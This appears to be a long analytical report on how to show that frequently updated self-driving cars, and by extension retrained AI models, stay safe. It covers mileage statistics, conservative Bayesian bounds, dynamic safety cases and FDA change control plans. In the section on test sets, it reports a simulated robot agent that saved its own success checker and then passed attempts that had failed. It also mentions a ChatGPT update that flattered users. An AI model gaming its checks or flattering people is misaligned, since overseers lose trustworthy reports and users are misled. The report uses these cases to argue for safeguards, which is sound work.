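Suppose a car has a chance *r* of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3. With a rate above 3/*n*, a car would drive that far without a fatal crash less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 10 million miles without a fatal crash, the bound is 30 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

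Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles in total.

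A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by completing the distance without a death, and even a fleet twice as safe would fail nearly four times in five.

Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving, because the test has to distinguish two similar death rates. Over five billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 43. The second number typically varies by six or seven by chance, so the difference is barely statistically significant. A fleet that really was 20% safer would produce a significant result only half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would require 215 billion.

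*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little with 43 expected deaths but much more for the short record of a single release, so the calculations below use exact methods for small numbers.

### Starting again at each release

If a company drives 30 million miles between releases and counts only the current version's miles, even a record without deaths gives an upper bound of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. The new version is probably much safer than that, but it has driven too few miles to show it.

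Thirty million miles is a realistic figure for Waymo. Its safety hub, a web page of crash statistics, listed 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026 and 271.3 million up to June, an increase of 50.7 million in three months. Waymo has said it drives more than four million miles a week, so 30 million takes seven or eight weeks. The hub does not list the interval between releases. About 11 weeks passed between the release that introduced the school-bus defect and the start of the hotfix, but Waymo may have issued other releases in between.

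| Time between releases, at 4 million miles a week | Miles on one version | Upper bound if nobody dies, per 100 million miles | Compared with the human rate of 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 million | 75 | 69 times |
| 4 weeks | 16 million | 19 | 17 times |
| 7.5 weeks | 30 million | 10 | 9 times |
| 13 weeks | 52 million | 5.8 | 5 times |

Injury crashes happen often enough to detect a change in safety sooner. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over four million miles, a release that crashed at the human rate would have about 15 such crashes instead of about three, so Waymo could tell within a week that the release was no safer than human drivers.

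Comparing a release with its predecessor takes longer. If an update doubled the injury rate, Waymo would need about 15 million miles, or nearly four weeks of driving at the current pace, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 250 million miles, or more than a year. By then Waymo would almost certainly have replaced that version.

### How risk builds up over many updates

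A release process that seems reliable for each update can still have a substantial chance of letting a serious fault through over many updates. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of carrying such a fault past testing, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

| Releases a year | Chance of at least one serious fault, at 1% per release | Chance per release that would keep the yearly figure at 5% |
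|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 52 | 41% | 0.1% |
| 1,752, or one every five hours, as at Cursor | Almost 100% | 0.003% |

The calculation assumes that faults occur independently. If several came from one gap in the tests, they would cluster. More years would have no faults and some would have several, but the average would stay at about one every two years.

The risk also depends on how long each fault stays in service. With weekly releases and eight weeks to find and fix each fault, the fleet would be driving with a serious fault about 8% of the time. Halving the time to a fix would reduce that exposure as much as halving the number of faults. Releasing less often would also introduce fewer faults, but it would delay fixes for known ones.

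### Carrying evidence forward

The strict approach is to ignore the old version's record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too severe. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

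Their group, centred on City, University of London, uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete set of starting probabilities, called a prior, but assessors seldom have grounds for choosing one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few statements an assessor can defend. It then considers every prior consistent with those statements and takes the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

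An old version's safety record supports a new version mainly through the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that the exact wording of this claim matters. If an assessor knows only that systems built by the new method usually turn out at least as safe as systems built by the old one, a very long clean record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. This is because the record suggests that the old version was unusually safe for its method, while the new version may be only typical of the better method. In one of the paper's examples, confidence begins to fall after about 500 million demands (a demand can be a trip) without a failure.

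The stronger statement, which they call unconditional improvement, avoids this. It holds that *however safe the old version really is*, the new one is at least as safe, with probability φ. The assessor also needs some initial confidence that each version meets an engineering goal ε, a failure rate stricter than the required limit *p*. If the old version's clean record is long enough, and the new version has driven *n* miles without a failure, the lowest justified confidence that the new version meets the limit approaches

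φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The formula weighs two possibilities. Either the new version shares the old one's safety and meets the goal ε, or the improvement has failed and the new version is only just worse than *p*. On release day *n* is zero, so the formula reduces to φ, the assessor's confidence in the change itself. Even an endless record for the old version can't guarantee more confidence in the new one than φ, and a shorter record guarantees less.

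Suppose the limit *p* is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and the goal ε is a tenth of that. An assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, and it then drives 30 million miles without a death. Then (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.968 and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 0.721, so the assessor's confidence rises to (0.9 × 0.968) / (0.9 × 0.968 + 0.1 × 0.721), or 92.4%.

| Prior confidence φ | Confidence on release day | After 30 million miles without a death | Miles without a death needed to reach 95% |
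|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 300 million |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 159 million |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 76 million |
| 95% | 95% | 96% | None |
| 99% | 99% | 99.3% | None |

An assessor who can justify a φ of 90% needs only about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But most of the confidence in every row comes from φ. Thirty million miles adds between less than one percentage point and seven points, so the argument is weak if the grounds for φ are weak.

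### Where the prior confidence could come from

Those grounds are strongest when the design limits what can go wrong. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can stop a system but does not otherwise change it. The new system should then fail dangerously only in situations where the old one did too. A small doubt remains because added safety equipment occasionally does harm.

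Fixing a known defect gives weaker grounds for relying on the old record. Fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so φ can't be higher than the share of similar fixes that did no harm. Retraining to correct a fault gives grounds that are at best this strong, because it changes many weights at once. Replacing a driving model with one of a different design is closer to the case covered by the weaker statement about methods, where, oddly, a very good old record can count against the new version.

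A company could try to establish φ from its own history. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 comparable updates in a row without a harmful one to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of updates do harm. At one update a week, that would take nearly six years. The company would also have to know that none of the 300 had made its cars more dangerous, and it lacks the mileage to know this for deaths.

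Confidence also falls over a series of updates. If each version has a 99% chance of being at least as safe as the one before, and the chances are independent, the probability that this is true of all 52 updates in a year is 59%. The latest version may still be safer than the first, since a later update can repair an earlier one's damage, but the step-by-step comparisons no longer guarantee it. To rely on an old safety record after a year of updates, a company would have to compare the newest version directly with a much older one that it had tested thoroughly.

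"No worse" also refers to the total failure rate, however the assessor defines failure. The release that caused Waymo's school-bus defect handled school buses worse than its predecessor, but may still have caused fewer injuries overall. An assessor who wants to protect children at bus stops has to make a separate claim about school buses, with its own φ and its own evidence.

### If the confidence is too high

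Suppose an assessor sets φ at 99% when one comparable update in ten does harm. On release day, the formula gives 99% confidence when only 90% is justified, so the assessor understates the doubt by a factor of ten. A clean record will not expose the mistake. A version with twice the human death rate would still have a 52% chance of driving 30 million miles without a death, and each of those miles would raise the calculated confidence.

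The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it takes what the assessor does state as given. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which costly assessments before operation proved badly wrong. The result also covers only whether the version meets the limit. A confidence of 90% does not show whether the other 10% includes the possibility that the version is 50 times as dangerous as a human driver.

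The formula also assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same risk, but a robotaxi that covers the same streets a thousand times is repeating much of the same test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor allows for such dependence, additional successes can eventually undermine a conservative claim. A very long run without failures could mean that the software is safe or that the trials were nearly identical.

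### Minor events in place of rare crashes

Since deaths are too rare to count, a company might count something more frequent and infer the death rate from it. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing that a fleet matches the human rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without a crash, compared with 275 million miles without a death for the death rate. Counting hard braking or near misses would give answers even sooner.

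Inferring the number of serious crashes from minor ones works only if the ratio between them stays fixed, and Waymo's data show that it can change a lot. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about 57 crashes with a serious injury or a death for every 1,000 with any reported injury. Waymo's published crash reductions imply that its cars had three such crashes among about 183 with any reported injury, or 16 per 1,000. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would therefore have overestimated the serious ones more than threefold. That error is on the cautious side, but a new version could raise the ratio, for example by braking earlier for cars ahead while missing more pedestrians at night.

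Changes in the types of crash can also be hard to see in the total. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and only 15 are collisions at junctions. If junction collisions had doubled, the total would have risen by about 8%, which would be easy to mistake for chance.

*CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and combines tests, field data and near misses into an explicit level of confidence. This helps engineers notice when a system gets worse in one situation, but it leaves less data for each estimate, and someone still has to justify the assumed link between near misses and crashes for each new version.

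The records must also be detailed enough to distinguish between kinds of failure. For example, a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned path can intervene unnecessarily, which is a nuisance, or fail to intervene when it should, which can kill someone. A log that records only "four failures" does not show which kind they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, prove bounds for both detailed and coarse logs and find that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

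### Replaying the old record in simulation

Before deploying a new version, developers can test it in simulation on the hardest situations its predecessors encountered, as Tesla does when it replays old failures. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

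Replay is probably the best quick source of evidence about φ, because it compares two versions on identical situations, which removes much of the chance variation that makes road comparisons slow. If the new version handles 3,000 replayed scenes without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate in such scenes. That bound applies only to scenes drawn from the same source, and a version that behaves differently will encounter other scenes.

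The answers also depend on the simulator, because engineers have to model how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad caution that such reconstructions may not be definitive, and their method does not account for this uncertainty.

### Releasing in stages

Some evidence of safety can come only from the road, so a staged release limits how many people are exposed while that evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give this practice a mathematical basis. They conservatively estimate the chance that the next limited stretch of driving will be free of failures, and let the stretch grow as safe operation builds up. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the mathematics behind such worst-case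 predictions. With this approach, a company has to show only that an accident is unlikely in the next 100,000 miles, which is easier than showing that the system will be safe over a billion.

How much a staged release helps depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, and an update causes one injury crash per 100,000 miles. Releasing it to every car at once would cause about 40 crashes in the first week. If the company releases it to 1% of the fleet in the first week and 10% in the second, it can expect four or five crashes over those two weeks and will probably stop the release. A fault that causes one crash per 10 million miles has only about a 4% chance of causing any in that time, so it would almost certainly reach the whole fleet.

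Running both versions in the same weeks also helps because weather and traffic affect them equally. But if a company releases weekly and keeps each version on 10% of the fleet for a month, it will have several versions on the road at once, each with a shorter record.

### What Waymo and Tesla publish

Waymo's headline figures pool all driverless miles across software versions. As of September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by software release would reduce statistical power, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' systems when studying features such as automatic braking. It does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough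 miles for one.

Three months of driving can lack the statistical power to show whether the crash rate has changed. The hub's March and June figures imply 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles between them, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 up to March. That rate is 25% lower, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.78, which includes the old rate. The period may also have covered several releases.

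Pooling is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but nearly useless for judging the latest release. If a new version doubled the injury rate and drove four million miles, the pooled figure would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Waymo accepts this distinction and judges new releases by its safety framework instead. The public can see the framework's criteria, but not how each release performed against them.

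Tesla also pools results across software versions. The methodology on its safety page compares FSD (Supervised) with manually driven Teslas and an estimated US average, and separates motorways from other roads and major collisions from minor ones. Tesla's fleet covers far more miles than Waymo's, so it could compare versions on fairly rare events within weeks. Lack of data is therefore a weaker reason for Tesla to omit the comparison than it is for Waymo.

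For most other companies, outsiders cannot calculate even a pooled crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles. Its article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

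## Safety cases designed to be updated

An earlier version's safety record supports a new version only as far as the company can justify its claim that the change did no harm. Checking that claim is slow if engineers have to reread the whole safety case after each retraining. Researchers have therefore proposed safety cases that record what each claim depends on, so that after a change to the system or a bad measurement, engineers know which claims to check again.

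### Claims tied to measurements

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a safety case that engineers keep revising while the system is in service. *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* (Habli) describes how to do this. Engineers identify the doubtful assumptions in the case and choose a measurement for each. They then monitor the measurements, work out how the results affect confidence in the claims, and change the system, the case or both.

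Some responses can be automatic. If part of an argument assumes light traffic, a rule can delete that branch when traffic exceeds a set density. Another rule assigns an engineer to urgently inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls too low. Habli's slides show why a fixed document is not enough. They include pages from a Boeing 757 handbook in which pilots had written their own notes and the official text no longer described how people flew the aircraft.

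UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to show when a safety case needs updating. *Toward a Safety Argumentation Lifecycle for Automated Vehicles* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) says that engineers have to revise the argument when a measurement breaches its threshold. New knowledge can also reopen a claim, even if it comes from an incident that matches no existing indicator.

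Denney and Pai (2024) write in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* that an indicator needs a metric, a threshold and an exposure, meaning the amount of operation over which to count. Their example is an aircraft that taxis itself using a camera and a neural network. One indicator allows at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. At 1,000 operations a day, a million would take 2.7 years. Engineers therefore also count earlier failures, such as the system not disengaging its perception software when it should.

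Denney and Pai are particularly concerned about "practical drift", in which operators relax safeguards to improve performance. An airport might let aircraft stray further from the centreline in good weather to clear the runway sooner. No accident follows, so people treat the new limit as safe even though the risk has grown. Retraining could have a similar effect if each version braked slightly later than the one before and none had yet crashed.

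*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) gives a rule for revising an estimate when new data arrives. If an event occurred 200 times in 100,000 missions, a rate of 0.2%, engineers would expect one event in the next 500. They keep the estimate if they see one event or none, but if they see four, they recalculate it as 204 in 100,500, or 0.203%.

This works badly if the last 500 missions used a retrained model, because pooling hides its own rate of 0.8%.

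Chance also causes false alarms. Even if the rate has not changed, two or more events will occur in 26% of such 500-mission periods. A safety case with 20 independent indicators of this kind would almost certainly have at least one false alarm per period. Higher thresholds would reduce false alarms, but real problems would take longer to detect.

The safety case also needs a rule for how a failed claim affects the claims above it. Denney and colleagues offer a strict version, in which the parent claim fails if any sub-claim fails, and a permissive one, in which the parent fails only if none of the other sub-claims is fully supported. The hypothetical hospital shuttle needs the strict rule because it must both detect pedestrians and stop safely after a sensor failure.

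### From missed frames to crashes

Denney and Pai criticise many indicator schemes for showing which claim is in doubt but not how much the risk has changed. Every retraining raises this problem, because engineers have to work out what the new test scores mean for safety on the road.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with two sample claims from templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021). The first is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles. The second is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them. The templates do not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

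Salay and colleagues propose a safety case that calculates the connection. For each hazard, it multiplies three upper bounds:

crash bound for one hazard = how often the situation arises × chance of a dangerous run of perception errors × chance that such a run causes a crash

The total risk is the sum of the risks from each hazard, plus an allowance for unlisted hazards. Retraining the detector directly changes only the lowest-level bounds, which are on its error rate per frame. Software can recalculate the higher-level claims from those bounds.

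The worked example is a car travelling at up to 40 km/h towards a stopped car, with a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. Physics and simulation showed that losing the brakes for 0.48 seconds at the worst moment, or about five frames, could cause a crash. The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, drops a car only after nine missed frames in a row. For a crash to happen, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of up to 55 frames.

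The researchers tested an existing detector on recordings from a small German city. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. They added a margin for sampling error, then calculated the chance of 14 or more misses by assuming that misses in different frames were independent.

The last column below adds an invented retrained detector and applies the same method to it.

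| | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames, ordinary scenes | 77 of 1,479 | 59 of 1,479 |
| Missed frames, crowded scenes | 3 of 67 | 6 of 67 |
| Upper bound on miss rate, ordinary scenes | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Upper bound on miss rate, crowded scenes | 11.0% | 18.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in an approach, ordinary scenes | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in an approach, crowded scenes | 1 in 485 | 1 in 10 |
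| Chance across all approaches | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 220 |

The retrained detector misses fewer frames overall, 65 compared with 80, but the upper bound on its crash rate is 45 times higher, at one crash per 110 km instead of one per 5,000 km. Both bounds rest on cautious assumptions by Salay and colleagues that the car meets this situation every 500 metres and that every dangerous run of misses ends in a crash. The real rates should be much lower, but a company that had claimed the original bound could not claim it for the new version.

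Three extra misses could easily be due to chance. The sensible next step would be to test a larger number of crowded scenes, which account for almost 90% of the original bound because so few were tested. If the original detector had been tested on 1,479 crowded frames instead of 67 and had missed 4.5% of them, its overall bound would have been about 1 in 88,000.

The published figure is also too optimistic, because the formula for the margin is unreliable when the detector has missed only three frames. An exact calculation at the same confidence level gives an upper bound of about 15% for crowded scenes, which changes the overall result from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 640.

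The independence assumption could matter even more. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably miss it in every frame. If this happened with one stopped car in 1,000, the chance of a dangerous run of misses would be at least 1 in 1,000, whatever the average miss rate. Retraining could change how misses cluster, so engineers should recheck this assumption as well as the bounds.

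### Tags that find stale evidence

A complete safety case contains many kinds of evidence, and before updating it engineers have to find the parts that a change affects. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022), from Fraunhofer and Siemens, presents a method for finding those parts, developed using a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its vision system detects an obstacle. A safety case that holds in one factory may fail in another with narrower corridors or faster vehicles.

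The method tags every piece of evidence and every assumption, and stores them in a database. Where possible, it also turns each item into a measurement or a logical formula. When something changes, a query on the relevant tags lists the items to check, and software can re-evaluate some of the formulas automatically.

According to one of their formulas, if the vehicle brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, nothing will hit it from behind as long as whatever follows stays at least its own braking distance back. If a faster vehicle starts using the corridor, engineers can put its braking distance into the formula and check whether the claim still holds.

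The tags below are invented, but they show how the method could work for the car approaching a stopped car.

| Evidence | Tags | Result of a query for "detector" |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames in the test set | detector, missed object | Stale, so engineers repeat the test |
| False braking is safe because following cars keep their distance | detector, false alarm, following car | Listed, but the formula still holds |
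| Losing the brakes for 0.48 seconds can cause a crash | brakes, speed | Not listed |
| The tracker keeps a car through eight missed frames and loses it at the ninth | tracker | Not listed |

After retraining, engineers run the query and mark the first item as stale. They then repeat the test and enter the new miss rates. With these rates, Salay's calculation gives a bound of 1 in 220 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the safety case requires 1 in 5,000, the claim fails, and the company has to keep the old detector, improve the new one or restrict where the car drives.

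The amount of rework depends on what the query finds. If all the evidence is still valid, engineers only update the stored parameters. If some is no longer valid, they may be able to restore it with more data or further training. Other changes require people to rewrite the argument itself. Cheng and colleagues give the example of replacing a detector that draws boxes around objects with one that labels every pixel, which requires a rewrite because the new detector makes different kinds of error.

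Their prototype displays the safety case as a tree and highlights invalid evidence in red. They acknowledge that the argument may have gaps, so engineers may need to repeat some tests even when every listed item still seems valid. They consider the method best suited to early prototypes. They did not measure how often a query misses something.

### The school-bus defect as a test

In Waymo's school-bus defect, a new method of predicting other road users' behavior caused an unchanged feature to make stopped cars drive on. A query for "prediction" would have listed that feature's evidence only if someone had recorded that the feature depended on the predictions. An engineer who thought of the feature as a rule for clearing the way might have tagged its tests "blocking" and "priority vehicle" instead.

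The braking example has a similar hidden dependency. The tracker accounts for nine of the 14 missed frames needed to cause a crash. If engineers changed the tracker so that it forgot a car after five missed frames, ten misses would cause a crash. The bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 160 without any change in the detector or its test results. Salay's template assumes that every other component works as designed, and the new tracker would satisfy that assumption. Engineers would notice the problem only if they had linked the number 14 to the tracker.

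*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, recommends recording which component versions each safety check ran against. When one of those versions changes, a rule marks the checks that depend on it as out of date. Test software can log the versions automatically, so nobody has to remember that a feature uses a prediction.

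If Waymo had tested the older feature with live predictions, such a log would have included the prediction software, and the August release would have made the test out of date. If Waymo had used recorded predictions, the log would also have needed to include the software version that produced them.

The drawback is that a simulation of the whole car runs every component, so any change makes every such test out of date and creates the rework that tags are meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun all the simulations automatically and use tags to choose which track tests and expert reviews to repeat.

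Rerunning a stale test also finds only the faults that the test can detect. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend including possible objections to a claim, which they call defeaters, in the safety case. One defeater could have been that the older feature might move a car forward if the software predicted that a stopped bus would leave. Including it would have exposed the dependency and suggested a test, but an engineer would have had to think of it first.

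Luo and colleagues inferred their rule from failures in earlier studies, and they list testing it over several generations of a robot as an open problem.

### Test sets that wear out

The test frames in Salay's safety case do not depend on the detector, so engineers can reuse them after every retraining. This saves labelling work, but the test results become less reliable if engineers also use the same frames to choose between versions of the detector.

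Suppose a team trains 20 detectors that all miss 9% of cars in crowded scenes. On 67 test frames, each detector has about a 14% chance of making three or fewer misses. If their errors vary independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. The team releases that one and reports a miss rate of 4.5% or less, at most half the true rate. The margin for sampling error does not correct for this, because its formula assumes the team tested only one detector.

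Engineers can also make a test set less informative without training on it. If they look at the model's failures on the test and collect similar scenes for the next round of training, the model improves on those kinds of scene while other weaknesses remain. After a year of weekly releases, a rising score may mostly reflect training data that has come to resemble the test.

A company can reduce the problem by keeping a separate test set for final release decisions, hiding individual failures from the training team and replacing the set regularly. The new frames should include a random sample of driving, since triggers capture some hazards more often than others. Each replacement makes scores harder to compare, so engineers would also need to test the old version on the new set.

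Automatic judges can also be wrong. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robot agent that saved its own program for checking whether an attempt had succeeded. Of the 699 later attempts that the program passed, 91% had actually failed. That run ended with a 4.6% success rate, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the program. The survey therefore recommends keeping a source of judgements that the system being updated cannot alter. A retraining loop that labels field data automatically needs this protection too.

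### Late warnings and slow paperwork

An indicator that counts harm can reopen a claim only after someone has been harmed. Habli distinguishes these lagging indicators from leading indicators, which measure events that tend to come before an accident. The number of times a car moves while a school bus has its stop arm out is a leading indicator, because most of these events injure nobody.

Habli argues that accidents are rarely total surprises. The information usually existed, but it was hard to find or analyse, or people gave it low priority. More indicators would capture more of it, but their false alarms would also take up engineers' attention.

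Updating the safety case can take longer than retraining the model. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025), a review of research on releasing automated-driving software quickly, cites an estimate that updating the safety case for a single bug fix may take up to two weeks. A new feature or a wider range of driving conditions takes longer. A retraining loop as fast as Cursor's would release 67 checkpoints in two weeks.

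Much of the delay comes from having to analyze the whole vehicle even when only one piece of software has changed. Much of this analysis is still manual, including working out what has changed and what the change affects, according to *DevOps Safety*, a position paper by Cassel, Beckman and colleagues with contributors from Scania, Magna and other companies. Cassel and colleagues expect that simply combining fast software releases with traditional safety methods would cause delays of many months at best and years at worst.

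Some companies release updates much faster. Nouri and colleagues report that AutoX, a developer of self-driving cars, could update its software within two days by using simulation and hardware tests. That figure shows how quickly the company could test and install an update, but not whether it updated the rest of its safety case as quickly.

Nouri and colleagues also discuss dividing a safety case into modules. Each component has a contract that specifies what it requires from other components and what it provides. If a retrained component still meets its contract, engineers do not have to re-examine the other modules.

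A contract might not have prevented the school-bus defect. In the earlier invented example, the new predictions were more accurate than the old, so they would have met any contract that required a minimum accuracy. Few engineers would think to write a contract that preserved the old software's underestimates.

Starting the safety case early can avoid some rework. Loba and colleagues criticise development processes that leave the safety case until just before release. Engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around what they have, and may discover late that an important test is missing.

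Checking each update can also improve performance. In one simulation that Luo and colleagues describe, a robot reached a success rate of 73.8% when it adopted retrained versions only after a test confirmed an improvement, compared with 65.8% when it retrained on a fixed schedule. But in another simulation, the system learned faster when it accepted every update. One of the two rules tested for screening updates was so strict that it rejected all of them.

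Developers still have little experience with complete dynamic safety cases. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, December 2025) says that practical applications "remain scarce".

### Language models

In 2024 Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. They combined UL 4600's indicators with arguments that software can partly check, and applied the method to a safety case about a model's ability to assist cyberattacks. Such a case might include the claim that a model is too weak to carry out an attack, based on its failure at a set of hacking tasks. Developers would have to reopen that claim if a later checkpoint solved one of the tasks, or if the old checkpoint solved one with better tools.

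The two technical methods are harder to apply to language models. Salay's calculation takes little work because the detector is one of several components and has a narrow task. In a chatbot, the same weights produce medical advice, computer code and refusals of dangerous requests. A query for evidence that depends on those weights would return almost every behavioural test in the safety case. End-to-end driving networks such as Tesla's have the same problem.

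Some evidence in a safety case would still hold after retraining, such as tests of the access controls on the company's servers. Evidence about a separate classifier that blocks dangerous replies might not, because the retrained model may phrase those replies differently. If a company can't repeat every test for every checkpoint, it needs a rule for when to run a full evaluation.

The leading laboratories' policies on severe risks have mainly used capability to decide when an updated model needs a new safety assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a gain equivalent to four times as much training compute or six months' accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered updated models that could plausibly reach a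 capability threshold for which the company had not yet documented adequate safeguards. It included small updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. Both companies revise these policies, so the 2025 rules may no longer be in force.

Neither rule suits small, frequent updates. A single update would rarely have met Anthropic's capability threshold, yet a loop that released a checkpoint every five hours would produce almost 900 updates in six months. OpenAI's rule did cover small updates with unexpected gains, but the company would have to test each update to discover such a gain.

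Capability thresholds also miss changes in behaviour. The April 2025 ChatGPT update was dangerous because it flattered people, which it could do without being better at hacking or biology. Fraser and colleagues found that small models complied with more unsafe requests after training on harmless material. OpenAI has since added behavioural tests to its release process, but a fast retraining loop also needs a limit on how much behaviour can change before a full review is required.

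Engineers should compare each retrained model with the last version they fully evaluated. Suppose a company lets the refusal rate for dangerous requests fall by up to 0.5 percentage points with each release. Twenty releases could each pass while the rate fell by ten points in total. If the company instead allowed a total fall of one point from the last fully evaluated version, the third release in a row to lose 0.5 points would trigger a new evaluation.

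## What regulators require when an approved product changes

Companies that retrain chatbots or coding agents mostly decide for themselves when an update needs a full review. Makers of medical software, and carmakers in Europe, must satisfy a regulator before the first sale, so the regulator also needs a rule for later versions. In the United States, makers of medical software can agree on some changes with the regulator in advance. European vehicle authorities decide case by case whether an update needs new tests. The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for systems that keep learning.

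### Medical software: changes agreed in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most higher-risk medical software in the United States before it goes on sale. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another application. For the most common type of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. A maker that retrained its software every month could therefore have three applications pending at once.

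A predetermined change control plan lets a device's maker release planned changes without applying to the FDA again. The maker describes the changes in its original application and can release them if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI on 4 December 2024, according to Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The latest version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that makers can use a plan on any of the three main routes to the US market.

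A plan has three parts: the planned changes; the methods for developing, testing and releasing them; and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The invented example below concerns software that reads head scans and alerts hospital staff to suspected strokes.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain up to four times a year on scans from more hospitals, so that the software misses fewer strokes |
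| Modification protocol | Test each version on 300 scans of strokes that the training team has never seen, and release it only if it misses no more of them than the authorised version did |
| Impact assessment | More alerts could distract staff, so the protocol also limits false alarms |

A worse version is more likely to pass if the protocol requires fewer scans. Suppose the authorised version misses 12% of strokes, or 36 of the 300. A retrained version that really misses 15% has about an 8% chance of passing. If the protocol required only 100 scans, that chance would be about 25%. The FDA can object to a small test when it reviews the plan, but it does not review the result of each test before the maker releases an update.

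The FDA also expects the impact assessment to compare the changed device with a version without any of the changes, and to consider the changes' combined effect. This helps catch small losses that add up and changes that combine badly, as those in OpenAI's April 2025 update did.

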